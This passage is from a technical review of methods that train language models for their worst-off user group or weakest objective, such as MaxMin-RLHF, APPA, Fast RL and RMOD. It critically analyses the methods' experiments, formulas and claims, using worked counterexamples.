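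The second stage trains the policy. At every step, the algorithm computes each group's average reward under the current policy and picks the group with the lowest. It then uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to update the policy to raise only that group's reward minus the KL penalty. The worst-off group gets all the weight until another group has the lowest average reward, unlike in group robust preference optimization, where every group keeps some weight.

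Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2, a small early language model, by having it continue film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of users cared only that reviews were positive, and 20% cared only that they were short. Ordinary training on the pooled comparisons produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The max-min model's reviews were positive and short. However, a review can easily be both, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when satisfying one group means disappointing the other.

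The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the users, with instructions about what to prefer. The experiment covered three pairs of groups with contrasting preferences. For each pair, the training data came from 60 users, 30 in each group, and the clustering step put all of them in the right group after four rounds.

To test how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices, Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of users in the first pair. With equal numbers, the model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%. Most of that drop had occurred by a ratio of two to one, where accuracy for the smaller group was 48.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy for the larger group had risen only to 72.8% at that ratio.

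They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won, judged by each group's standards. Group B is the minority in the last row.

| Training | Pair 1, A | Pair 1, B | Pair 2, A | Pair 2, B | Pair 3, A | Pair 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
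| One reward, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| One reward, ten to one | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

With a ten-to-one majority, ordinary training made the model worse for the minority than it was before training, and max-min training avoided this in all three pairs. But each figure comes from only 50 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval that extends about 14 points either way. Averaged over the three pairs, group B's advantage from max-min training is 12 points. That would be roughly twice its standard error if all the judgements were independent, but they weren't, because every pair used the same prompts.

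The ten-to-one comparison also favors the method, which appears to have learned its rewards from evenly split users. The fairer baseline is the single reward trained on equal groups, and group B's average gain over it is only about 4 points, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 was used as both the users and the judge, so the results may not carry over to people.

### Least favourable weights

The methods of Ramesh and Chakraborty search for the right weights while the model is learning. A developer can also find the weights first and then train the model once. This uses the same exchange of maximum and minimum as the game over objectives, with groups in place of objectives, and it works if all the groups send the same prompts. The opponent commits to the least favourable weights, and the developer responds with the best policy for those weights.

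That response has an exact formula. For fixed weights, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(\sum_g \alpha_g r_g(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r_g$ is the reward of group $g$, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The value it achieves, after the KL penalty, is

$$V(\alpha) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\sum_g \alpha_g r_g(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]\right].$$

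Evaluating this formula doesn't require a trained policy. A developer can sample answers from the reference model, score them with each group's reward model, and find the weights that minimize $V$. This search takes little compute because $V$ is convex and has only one variable per group. The developer then trains a policy on the weighted reward in the ordinary way.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) developed this two-stage approach for the related problem of making a model more helpful while requiring a minimum gain in safety. In the paper's experiments, the estimated weight on safety settled after about 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 sampled answers per prompt, the estimate tended to be too high.

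In an appendix, Huang and colleagues suggest using the approach for MaxMin-RLHF, and claim that it becomes even simpler there because the least favourable weights always fall on a single group. The developer would only have to compute $V$ for each group alone and train for the group with the lowest value.

A small example shows that this is wrong. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible answers, which the reference model gives with equal probability, and let $\beta = 1$. Group 1 assigns the answers rewards of 1 and 0, and group 2 assigns them 0 and 1. If group 1 has weight $\alpha$ and group 2 has the rest,

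$$V(\alpha) = \log\frac{e^{\alpha} + e^{1-\alpha}}{2}.$$

$V$ is $\log((e+1)/2)$, about 0.62, when all the weight is on either group, and falls to exactly 0.5 when the weights are equal. The least favourable weighting therefore includes both groups.

In this example, training for one group lowers the other group's reward. The best policy for group 1 gives the first answer 73% of the time. Group 2 then gets an average reward of 0.27, or 0.16 after subtracting the KL penalty. The best policy for equal weights is the reference model, which gives both groups an average reward of 0.5 with no KL penalty.

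The claim would be correct for a fixed policy, because the opponent can then put all the weight on the group with the lowest score. After the exchange, the policy responds to the weights. If the opponent puts all the weight on one group, the policy can specialise in that group and score well, so the opponent often does better by spreading the weight across groups with conflicting wishes. Weighting a single group is enough only if the policy trained for that group gives every other group at least as high a reward as it gives that one.

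That condition can hold even when groups disagree. If group 2's rewards in the example were 2 and 3 instead of 0 and 1, it would be better off than group 1 under every policy, and training for group 1 alone would be right. We can't distinguish these two cases using human comparisons, because group 2 prefers the second answer by the same margin in both.

The example also helps explain how MaxMin-RLHF can work even though each update serves a single group. A step towards group 1 leaves group 2 worse off, so the next step goes back towards group 2. The policy stays close to the best blend if the steps are small, but swings back and forth if they are large.

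### Small groups and stalled training

Training a separate reward model for each group keeps a small group from being outvoted, but leaves that group's model with little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the GPT-2 experiment with different minority shares and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share fell. The minority needed about 20% of the data to be served nearly as well as the majority. A reward model's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a model trained on 1% of the data has about ten times the error of one trained on all of it. When the worst-off group is also the smallest, max-min training puts the most weight on the least reliable reward model.

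SharedRep-RLHF assumes that groups have some tastes in common. It adds a layer to the reward model, shared by all groups, that turns an answer's features into a few general traits. Each group has its own weights on those traits, while comparisons from all groups train the shared layer. Policy training still maximises the reward of the lowest-scoring group.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. For the mathematics problems, both groups gave correctness 20% of the weight, but the majority otherwise wanted short solutions and the minority wanted long, step-by-step ones. The table shows the minority's average score under each method.

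| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards reached 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the mathematics, so errors in the reward models still lowered both methods' scores considerably. The shared layer helped at every minority proportion tested on the reviews. On the mathematics it helped only up to 10%, and separate reward models did better at 15% and 20%. This is plausibly because the two groups have little in common there, so a shared layer may do more harm than good once the minority has enough data of its own.

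The mathematics results are also erratic. More data on a group shouldn't make it worse off, but MaxMin-RLHF scored higher with a 1% minority than with a 5% or 10% one, and SharedRep-RLHF did slightly worse at 20% than at 1%. These differences are far larger than the reported margins of 0.002 to 0.004, which suggests that the margins leave out much of the variation between training runs.

The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for every group that depends on the size of the whole dataset. But only a group's own comparisons provide information about its weights on the shared traits, so the weights of a group that supplied none would be unknown no matter how much data the other groups provided.

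The estimate of how much data the method needs relies on another doubtful claim, that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy is most random. Suppose one group gives two answers rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives both a reward of 5. The second group's ideal policy is more random because that group doesn't care which answer it gets, but the first group is always worse off.

Another weakness of training on the minimum is that each update uses feedback from only one group. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) warn that learning may stall once that group has improved. Their method is meant for groups that won't share their data. A central server generates answers, and each group scores them privately and sends back only the scores.

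APPA gives every group some weight at every step. For each group it keeps a running score $h_g$, made up of 80% of the old value and 20% of the group's latest average reward. The weights are then

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(1-h_j)/0.1}}.$$

If two groups have running scores of 0.7 and 0.8, the first gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. APPA uses these weights to combine the groups' scores for each answer into one reward, which it passes to PPO. When the typical spread of the groups' scores is less than about a tenth of their mean, APPA switches to a plain average.

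Srewa and colleagues compared APPA with the plain average and the pure minimum on two collections of survey questions, using three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. One task was to predict how a group's answers would be distributed, and the other was to rank the options by popularity. The targets came from another model trained on the surveys. APPA raised the worst group's score by up to 28% over the plain average. On the international survey, it had the highest average and the highest worst-group score for all three models in both tasks. With Gemma-2-2B, APPA's average score for predicting distributions was 0.861, and its score for the worst country was 0.843.

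The pure minimum did better than APPA in two cases on a survey of American demographic groups. When predicting distributions, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had an average score of 0.823 with the minimum and 0.780 with APPA. In the ranking task, Llama-3.2-3B had a slightly higher worst-group score with the minimum (0.294 against 0.285) but a much lower average (0.434 against 0.499).

The pure minimum usually lost even on the worst group's score, which is odd because a method that fully maximised the minimum could not lose on that measure, at least on its training data. Training must therefore have fallen short of that maximum. Stalled learning would explain this, but Srewa and colleagues mention it only as a risk and don't measure it. Training may also have optimised a slightly different target, if the rule took the lowest group score separately for each answer instead of comparing the groups'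 averages.

Group robust preference optimization shrinks the weights of better-off groups but never to zero, so Srewa and colleagues are wrong to say that it, like MaxMin-RLHF, discards the contributions of all but the worst group. It is similar to APPA, and the two differ mainly in how long past results affect a group's weight. Group robust preference optimization adds up all of a group's past losses, so a group that did badly early on can keep a high weight long after it has caught up. In APPA, a score from ten steps ago has only about a tenth of its original influence. The experiments don't compare the two methods, so they can't show whether reducing the influence of older results is an improvement.

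## How is a model trained for its weakest objective?

Training for the weakest objective uses the same kind of game as training for the worst-off group, but puts the weights on rewards instead of groups. It needs one reward for each objective and no information about who the users are. Developers more often use a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, so the case for a more elaborate method depends on what that sum can miss.

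### What a weighted sum misses

*Optimizing Language Models with Fair and Stable Reward Composition in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how many times the Los Angeles Lakers have won the basketball finals. A short answer that gives only the right number scores 1.0 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. A longer answer that adds details about other finals, some of them wrong, scores 0.3 for factuality and 1.0 for completeness. With equal weights both answers score 0.65, so training on the weighted sum favors neither. With slightly more weight on completeness, the answer with errors scores higher.

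Suppose the model could also give a balanced answer that scores 0.6 on both objectives. No fixed weights would pick it, because under any weights one of the lopsided answers gets at least 0.65. The Pareto front is the set of results at which no objective can rise without another falling. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that fixed weights miss the results where this front curves inward.

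Training for the worst objective wouldn't produce the balanced answer either. A policy that gives each lopsided answer half the time averages 0.65 on both objectives, which is higher than the balanced answer's 0.6. Whenever the policy can mix answers freely, averaging over them fills in the dent in the trade-off curve. The balanced answer is best only under a stricter target that takes the minimum within each answer.

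If the policy can mix freely, ordinary training with the KL penalty and the right fixed weights leads to the max-min policy. These least favourable weights exist for objectives just as they do for groups that send the same prompts, but the developer has to find them, which is the hard part. Lu and colleagues add that, in practice, some objectives are much easier to learn than others. Under fixed weights, an objective that has stopped improving keeps its full share of the training signal.

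### Fast RL

Fast RL, the method of Li and colleagues, looks for the weights while the model is learning, through the same game between a policy and an opponent who picks the weights. For each batch of prompts, the algorithm scores the policy's answers on every objective and changes the weights by the rule

$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k\, e^{-\lambda r_k}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\lambda r_j}},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight on objective $k$, $r_k$ is the reward on it and $\lambda$ sets how fast the weights move. It then passes the weighted reward, minus the KL penalty, to PPO. This is the update from group robust preference optimization with the sign reversed, because a high reward is good and a high loss is bad. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix leaves out the minus sign. With a positive $\lambda$ it would give the most weight to the strongest objective.

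For objectives that conflict, Li and colleagues smooth the rewards and add a bias $b_k$ to the exponent, so that a developer can favour one objective. They don't state how strong the effect is, but it can be worked out from the update rule. Each update multiplies the old weights, so a constant bias accumulates from batch to batch. Two weights stop changing when their rewards are equal if there is no bias, but with a bias of 0.2 on factuality and $\lambda = 1$, they stop only when the factuality reward is 0.2 higher, so the developer in effect chooses the final gap between the rewards.

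Li and colleagues also describe their target as the average reward minus a penalty for uneven rewards. For two objectives, this description is exact because the lower score equals the mean minus the standard deviation, as in 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. For three objectives, the multiple of the standard deviation that must be subtracted depends on the scores and can lie anywhere between 0.71 and 1.41, so no fixed multiple always gives the lowest score.

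In the first of three tests, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with two to four automatic measures of text quality as rewards. They then showed GPT-4 the replies to 50 dialogues. GPT-4 chose Fast RL's reply in 66% of the dialogues, against 22% for a method with a threshold on each reward and 10% for fixed weights. That lead is too large to be due to chance. However, they had asked GPT-4 for the "most moderate" reply, which may not be the best one. The Fast RL model also contradicted itself when asked whether it ate a lot of vegetables, replying, "No I don't eat anything, but I do eat rice and beans."

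The rewards in this test also had very different scales. BLEU stayed below 0.005 throughout training, while another reward was above 0.4. Unless the developer rescales the rewards first, BLEU will always count as the weakest objective, however good the replies are.

The second test, on question answering, gives the clearest picture of what the method does. The table shows average rewards on the test questions.

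| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.469 | 0.793 | 0.225 |
| Fixed weights chosen by experts | 0.518 | 0.823 | 0.226 |
| Fast RL | 0.518 | 0.822 | 0.243 |

Fixed weights barely changed completeness, the lowest score. Fast RL raised it a little, with almost no loss in the other two scores. When GPT-4 compared 50 answers with the starting model's, Fast RL won 30% of the comparisons and lost 8%, while fixed weights won 22% and lost 22%.

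In the third test, on helpfulness and safety, the gains over equal weights were smaller. A 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 44.9% of the time, up from 44.3% with equal weights, and gave more helpful answers than the starting model 71.3% of the time, up from 68.8%.

### Robust Multi-Objective Decoding

Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), a method by Son and colleagues, steers the language model as it writes, without changing its parameters. Reward models can only grade finished answers, so RMOD evaluates unfinished ones with a *value function* for each objective, which predicts the reward an answer would get if the reference model completed it. To train these functions, Son and colleagues had the reference model write several answers to each prompt and graded them with the reward models. They then trained a smaller network to predict the final reward from every partial answer.

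RMOD builds an answer in blocks. The reference model proposes, say, 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). The value functions score each continuation on every objective. RMOD then looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_i)\, \exp\Big(\lambda \sum_k w_k V_k(z_i)\Big),$$

where $z_i$ is a proposed continuation, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_i)$ is its probability under the reference model and $V_k(z_i)$ is its value on objective $k$. These are the least favourable weights for that block, with $\lambda$ playing the part of $1/\beta$, so a large $\lambda$ means a weak KL penalty. RMOD adds the continuation with the highest weighted value to the answer and repeats the process for the next block.

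RMOD solves for the weights again at each block, so the emphasis can shift within one answer. In one example, truthfulness got most of the weight for the first two blocks, then some of it moved to safety. RMOD therefore protects the weakest objective within each answer, not just on average.

In another example, the model was asked what it thought was the ugliest part of its body. With equal weights, it answered that it had no body and ended with remarks on kindness and creativity, scoring 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. RMOD's answer went on to discuss beauty standards and suggested where to find help with body image, scoring 1.41 and 1.15. RMOD's answer has the higher total, so equal weights should have favoured it too, but a method that builds an answer from sampled blocks can easily miss it.

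Son and colleagues report that $\lambda$ controls how concentrated the weights are. The weights stayed nearly equal when $\lambda$ was small, but most of the weight went to harmlessness, the weaker objective in that test, when $\lambda$ was large.

The exact solution can do the opposite. Suppose the reference model proposes two equally likely continuations. The first scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the second scores 0 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness. Harmlessness has the lower average, 0.4 against 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, so the opponent puts all the weight on harmlessness. At $\lambda = 10$ the policy could respond to that weighting by nearly always choosing the second continuation, so the opponent moves 43% of the weight to helpfulness.

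The reported pattern probably comes from how RMOD searches for the weights. It starts each block with equal weights and makes a limited number of updates, whose size grows with $\lambda$, so when $\lambda$ is small the weights stay close to equal. A developer can still use $\lambda$ to choose a point between the average and the minimum, but the value needed depends on how many updates the search makes.

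For the main comparison, Son and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and 1,024 prompts from a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-4o grade each answer separately on the two objectives. An answer won if the lower of its two grades beat the lower of the two grades for the reference model's answer.

| Method | Worst-case reward | Win rate judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
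| RMOD | 1.27 | 59.1% |
| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's answers | 1.00 | 57.9% |
| Equal weights, same block-by-block method | 1.12 | 57.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, equal weights | 0.78 | 54.6% |
| DPO, equal weights | 0.39 | 52.8% |

RMOD clearly leads on the rewards it was built to raise. With the independent judge, its lead over equal weights is only 1.5 percentage points, about the standard error of a single win rate. Choosing the most helpful of 16 complete answers while ignoring harmlessness did almost as well, with a win rate of 58.5%.

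Another comparison shows a risk of maximising the minimum reward. Son and colleagues scored each complete answer by the lower of its two rewards and picked the answer with the highest score. The judged win rate fell from 54.2% with 8 candidates to 52.6% with 16. They attribute the drop to the harmlessness reward model, whose mistakes become easier to exploit as the number of candidates grows. The minimum depends entirely on whichever reward is lowest, so it is exposed to that reward model's errors.

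With five objectives, including safety, truthfulness and following instructions, equal weights improved the others at the expense of safety. RMOD raised safety the most, and Son and colleagues describe its losses on the other objectives as minimal. When they removed safety, leaving four objectives that tend to rise together, RMOD had higher average rewards than equal weights on all four. If the equal-weight sum had been optimised perfectly, RMOD could have done better on every objective only by moving further from the reference model, so some of its advantage may come from imperfections in the search.

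A third test used up to ten values, such as autonomy, compassion and the right to life. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than equal weighting for every number of values, but both rewards fell as Son and colleagues added more values. Part of that decline comes from taking a minimum, because adding a score can lower the minimum but can't raise it. When they added the values in reverse order, the worst-case reward for the first two was lower than in the original order, which suggests that a few values were especially hard to satisfy.

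Finding the weights adds less than 5% to the time that block-by-block selection takes. But the selection itself is slow, and RMOD takes about ten times as long per token as the reference model alone. The fine-tuned copy in the table avoids this slowdown and keeps most of the gain.

### Softer ways to favour weak scores

A strict minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring objective. Developers can instead reshape each reward so that improvements count for more when the score is low, then add up the reshaped rewards.

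Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a transformation from the aim of producing answers that are good in every respect. They call an answer good on an objective if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. For harmlessness, the reference can be a polite refusal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of being good is $\sigma(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}))$. The subtraction also supplies the fixed zero that Bradley-Terry rewards lack. Training then uses the reward

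$$u(x,y) = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

If people judge each objective independently, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on all of them. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy under the KL penalty then multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the probability that the answer is good on all objectives.

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two objectives, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards have the same sum, about 4.4, because going from 90% to 99% adds as much reward as going from 90% to 45% removes. The transformed rewards favour the balanced answer, which is good on both objectives 81% of the time, compared with 45% for the unbalanced one. The slope of the transformed reward with respect to the ordinary reward is one minus the probability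 of being good. For the unbalanced answer, a small gain in ordinary reward on the weak objective therefore counts 55 times as much as the same gain on the strong one.

Summing the logarithms still penalizes a weak objective less than taking the minimum does. An answer with a 60% chance on both objectives would pass both tests only 36% of the time, so it ranks below the lopsided answer under summed logarithms but above it under a minimum.

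Which rule is right depends partly on whether judgements on different objectives are independent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate reward models can't show how those judgements are correlated. If everyone who objects to an answer on its stronger objective also objects to it on its weaker one, the chance that it passes both tests is the lower of the two chances, so the minimum would be exact and the product would be too low.

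Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. An answer won if it beat the starting model's typical answer in both helpfulness and harmlessness. At every distance from the starting model, models trained on the transformed rewards won more often than those trained on the best of nine weighted sums. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage after light training to the requirement that answers be both helpful and harmless. After heavy training, most of the advantage came from less exploitation of the reward models. In experiments with a single objective, models trained on untransformed rewards increasingly wrote lists or told users to see a professional, and the transformation made both less common.

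The reference answers play the same role as weights in an ordinary sum. If an objective has a lower reference, it reaches the flat part of its curve sooner, and training shifts to the other objectives. The developer still has to decide how much each objective matters, but does so by setting a standard of quality for each one.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from the Inada conditions in economics. These say that a good such as bread is enormously valuable to someone who has none and that each extra loaf is worth less than the last. With their preferred settings, the transformed reward is

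$$T(r) = \begin{cases} \log(1 + r) & \text{if } r > 0, \\ 2r & \text{if } r \le 0. \end{cases}$$

Moving from 0 to 3 adds 1.4, while moving from 0 to −3 subtracts 6. A developer can shift the threshold away from zero and change both the penalty below it and how quickly gains above it lose value. The formula subtracts 2 for every point below the threshold, so unlike the economists' condition, it doesn't make the penalty steeper as the score gets worse.

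Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied this only to harmlessness and left helpfulness unchanged, so their model gives harmlessness special protection even when it is not the weakest objective. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model and had a larger one compare its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the transformed version won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. But the plain sum was a weak baseline, because the model trained on it added smiley faces and medical disclaimers to its answers, even when the question was about hot dog toppings.

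The results depend heavily on the settings. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues reduced the penalty below the threshold from 2 to 1, the helpfulness win rate fell to 7% because the model avoided answering. It's surprising that a weaker penalty for harmful answers made the model more evasive. Removing the logarithm and keeping the stronger penalty gave 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness, a better balance than the preferred settings on test data. The developer would have to retune these settings for each new model, and a small change could have a large effect.

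### Minimums and floors

A developer who cares about one objective in particular can set a floor under it. The policy then has to solve a constrained problem such as

$$\max_{\pi}\ s_{\text{helpful}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{\text{harmless}}(\pi) \ge c.$$

Training usually adds a term $\mu\,(s_{\text{harmless}} - c)$ to the reward. The algorithm raises the multiplier $\mu$ while the model is below the floor and lowers it towards zero once the model is above it. Safe RLHF, which supplied the data for Fast RL's safety test, works this way.

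The worst-objective target resembles a floor under every objective, raised as high as the model can manage:

$$\max_{\pi,\,t}\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_k(\pi) \ge t \ \text{ for every objective } k.$$

Setting a floor on harmlessness and maximizing the minimum score can lead to different choices of model. Suppose one model scores 0.90 on helpfulness and 0.70 on harmlessness, and another scores 0.75 on both. A harmlessness floor of 0.70 selects the first, because it is safe enough and more helpful, while the max-min rule selects the second, because its lowest score is higher. If the developer raises the floor to 0.80, neither model qualifies, and the developer learns that something else has to change. The max-min rule would still select the second model, even if a harmlessness score of 0.75 is far too dangerous to release.

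Maximizing the lowest score can also make a model less safe. If a model scores 0.99 on harmlessness and 0.70 on helpfulness, max-min training will trade harmlessness for helpfulness until the scores are equal or no further trade is possible. A floor of 0.98 on harmlessness would limit this loss. The floor can be defined on its own terms, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses, so harmlessness and helpfulness don't need a common scale. But the developer has to know what level is acceptable and achievable. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier constrained method needed the true quality of its outputs to find its thresholds.

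Training doesn't always bring every reward up to its minimum level. In Li and colleagues' dialogue test, the method with thresholds was competitive when it used two rewards but became unstable with three. They attribute the instability to the method requiring every reward to pass a threshold, whether or not the rewards conflict.

### When raising one objective lowers another

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared nine ways of combining objectives, including equal weights, a floor method and a smoothed version of the Chebyshev method, which targets the largest shortfall. They call it interference when one objective falls well below its own peak while another improves.

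They find that a small training step changes an objective's average score by approximately

$$\eta\ \mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R), \qquad \text{where } R = \sum_j w_j r_j.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the covariance is computed over the policy's own answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. An objective rises if the answers that score well on it also tend to score well on the combined reward. If all the weight is on the weakest objective, then $R$ is that objective's reward, and raising it lowers every objective that has a negative covariance with it.

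For the two Lakers answers, given equally often, the covariance between factuality and completeness is −0.12, so each step towards completeness lowers factuality. If the model also gives a useless third answer just as often, with a score of 0 on both objectives, the covariance becomes slightly positive, because moving away from the useless answer improves both. Two objectives can therefore improve together early in training, while the model still gives bad answers, and conflict later.

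Lu and Jiang saw this kind of reversal when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They counted an answer as clear if it showed numbered or signposted steps, and as concise if it was shorter than the average so far. With equal weights, accuracy rose from 0.02 to about 0.50 and then fell back. The table gives the final scores for training on one objective or on all three.

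| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Training for accuracy also made the answers clearer, but training for clarity alone eventually ruined accuracy. The covariance between two objectives is the same in both directions at any one moment, but over a whole run it matters which objective is trained, because each moves the model toward a different set of answers. Conciseness is the extreme case, since the shortest possible answers contain no solution.

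The effect of giving more weight to the weakest objective therefore depends on which objective it is. Here accuracy ended up lowest under equal weights. Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when the covariance between its reward and the training signal drops below a target, so the weight can rise before the objective's score falls. At the highest target they tried, the weight on accuracy grew from 33% to 74% of the total. Accuracy's final score rose from 0.358 to 0.435, and conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Lower targets had little or no effect. In news summarisation, COVER couldn't stop the summaries from shrinking to a few words and losing most of their content.

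A test on following instructions was harder for methods that target a minimum or a floor. Lu and Jiang measured helpfulness by the number of words, up to 150, and also rewarded short answers, so the two objectives conflicted. The Chebyshev method ended up producing one-token replies, which scored 1.000 for conciseness and 0.000 for helpfulness. The floor method scored 0.582 for conciseness, below its floor of 0.85. Equal weights kept every objective at 0.69 or above, and COVER kept them all above 0.71.

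Equal weights reached a much higher minimum, so the failure lies in the training, as it did with the pure minimum in the APPA experiments. The covariance formula suggests why the model couldn't recover. Once nearly all its answers are a single token, they earn the same rewards, so the covariances vanish and no choice of weights produces a gradient to train on.

The language model matters as much as the method. On the mathematics problems, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and 18 of those used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved all three objectives, and only equal weights showed interference. Lu and Jiang suggest that training is more likely to stall on easy objectives when a model gives little probability to the best answers. Accuracy on the mathematics problems also fell from its peak even though its covariance with the combined reward was almost never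 negative, so covariance doesn't explain every decline.

Correcting for conflict can also go too far. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) start from an algorithm that adjusts each training step to help whichever objective would otherwise improve least. They warn that in large language models, this adjustment can favour an objective that the user considers unimportant. They therefore cap each objective's weight in the adjustment at the weight the user gave it. If a user gives two objectives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the adjustment would use 0.1 and 0.9, the cap reduces the 0.9 to 0.2. The second objective then counts twice as much as the first in the adjustment, instead of nine times as much.

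Chen and colleagues prove that at any point where this training settles, no small step can improve the user's weighted sum. The adjustment affects the path of training, but an objective with a small weight may still end up with a low score.

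## Is the worst-off user a person, a group or a set of prompts?

The methods for the worst-off group raise the lowest score among whatever groups the developer defines. A group can consist of people who want different answers to the same prompt than others do, like the users who prefer cheerful answers and those who don't. It can also consist of people who want much the same as everyone else but send different prompts, because they write in Swahili or in imperfect English. A developer can instead group prompts by topic or difficulty, regardless of who sent them. A group can also be a single user, whose bad results would be hidden by a larger group's average.

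### Visible and hidden groups

How much the groups conflict depends on whether the model can distinguish them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a minimal example. Half the users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite preferences. A model that can't distinguish the two groups averages 0.5 however it answers, but one that can identify each user's group can give everyone their preferred answer and average 1.

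Hidden groups are like multiple objectives in that one answer has to satisfy all of them, and a gain for one may be a loss for another. Robust Multi-Objective Decoding would work unchanged if each of its reward models represented a hidden group instead of an objective.

Group robust preference optimization makes the groups visible by attaching a label, such as the name of a country, to every prompt. A prompt $x$ from group $g$ becomes $x_g$, so the same question from Nigeria and from Japan counts as two prompts, and the policy can answer them differently. Proposition 2 of Ramesh and colleagues concerns the policy that solves

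$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x_g,\ y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_g)}\left[ r(x_g,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_g)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_g)\big).$$

One solution to the worst-group problem is the policy that ordinary training on the average targets. That policy gives every labelled prompt its best possible distribution of answers, so it maximises each group's score separately, and no other policy can have a higher lowest group score. Ramesh and colleagues argue from this that building the worst-group requirement into policy training instead of reward fitting would lead to the same loss. The same fact also implies that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, worst-group training would gain nothing over ordinary training.

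Even when a model is given each user's group, the groups share its limited parameters and training effort, so improving results for one can worsen them for another. In the artificial test by Ramesh and colleagues, the policy received each user's group as input but had only four parameters. The ideal values were (1, 3, 1, 3) for one group and (3, 1, 3, 1) for the other. No single setting could match both, but a separate set of parameters for each group could have.

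When the groups are visible, the policy no longer has to compromise between them, so there is always a least favourable weighting that puts all the weight on a single group. Huang and colleagues claimed this more generally.

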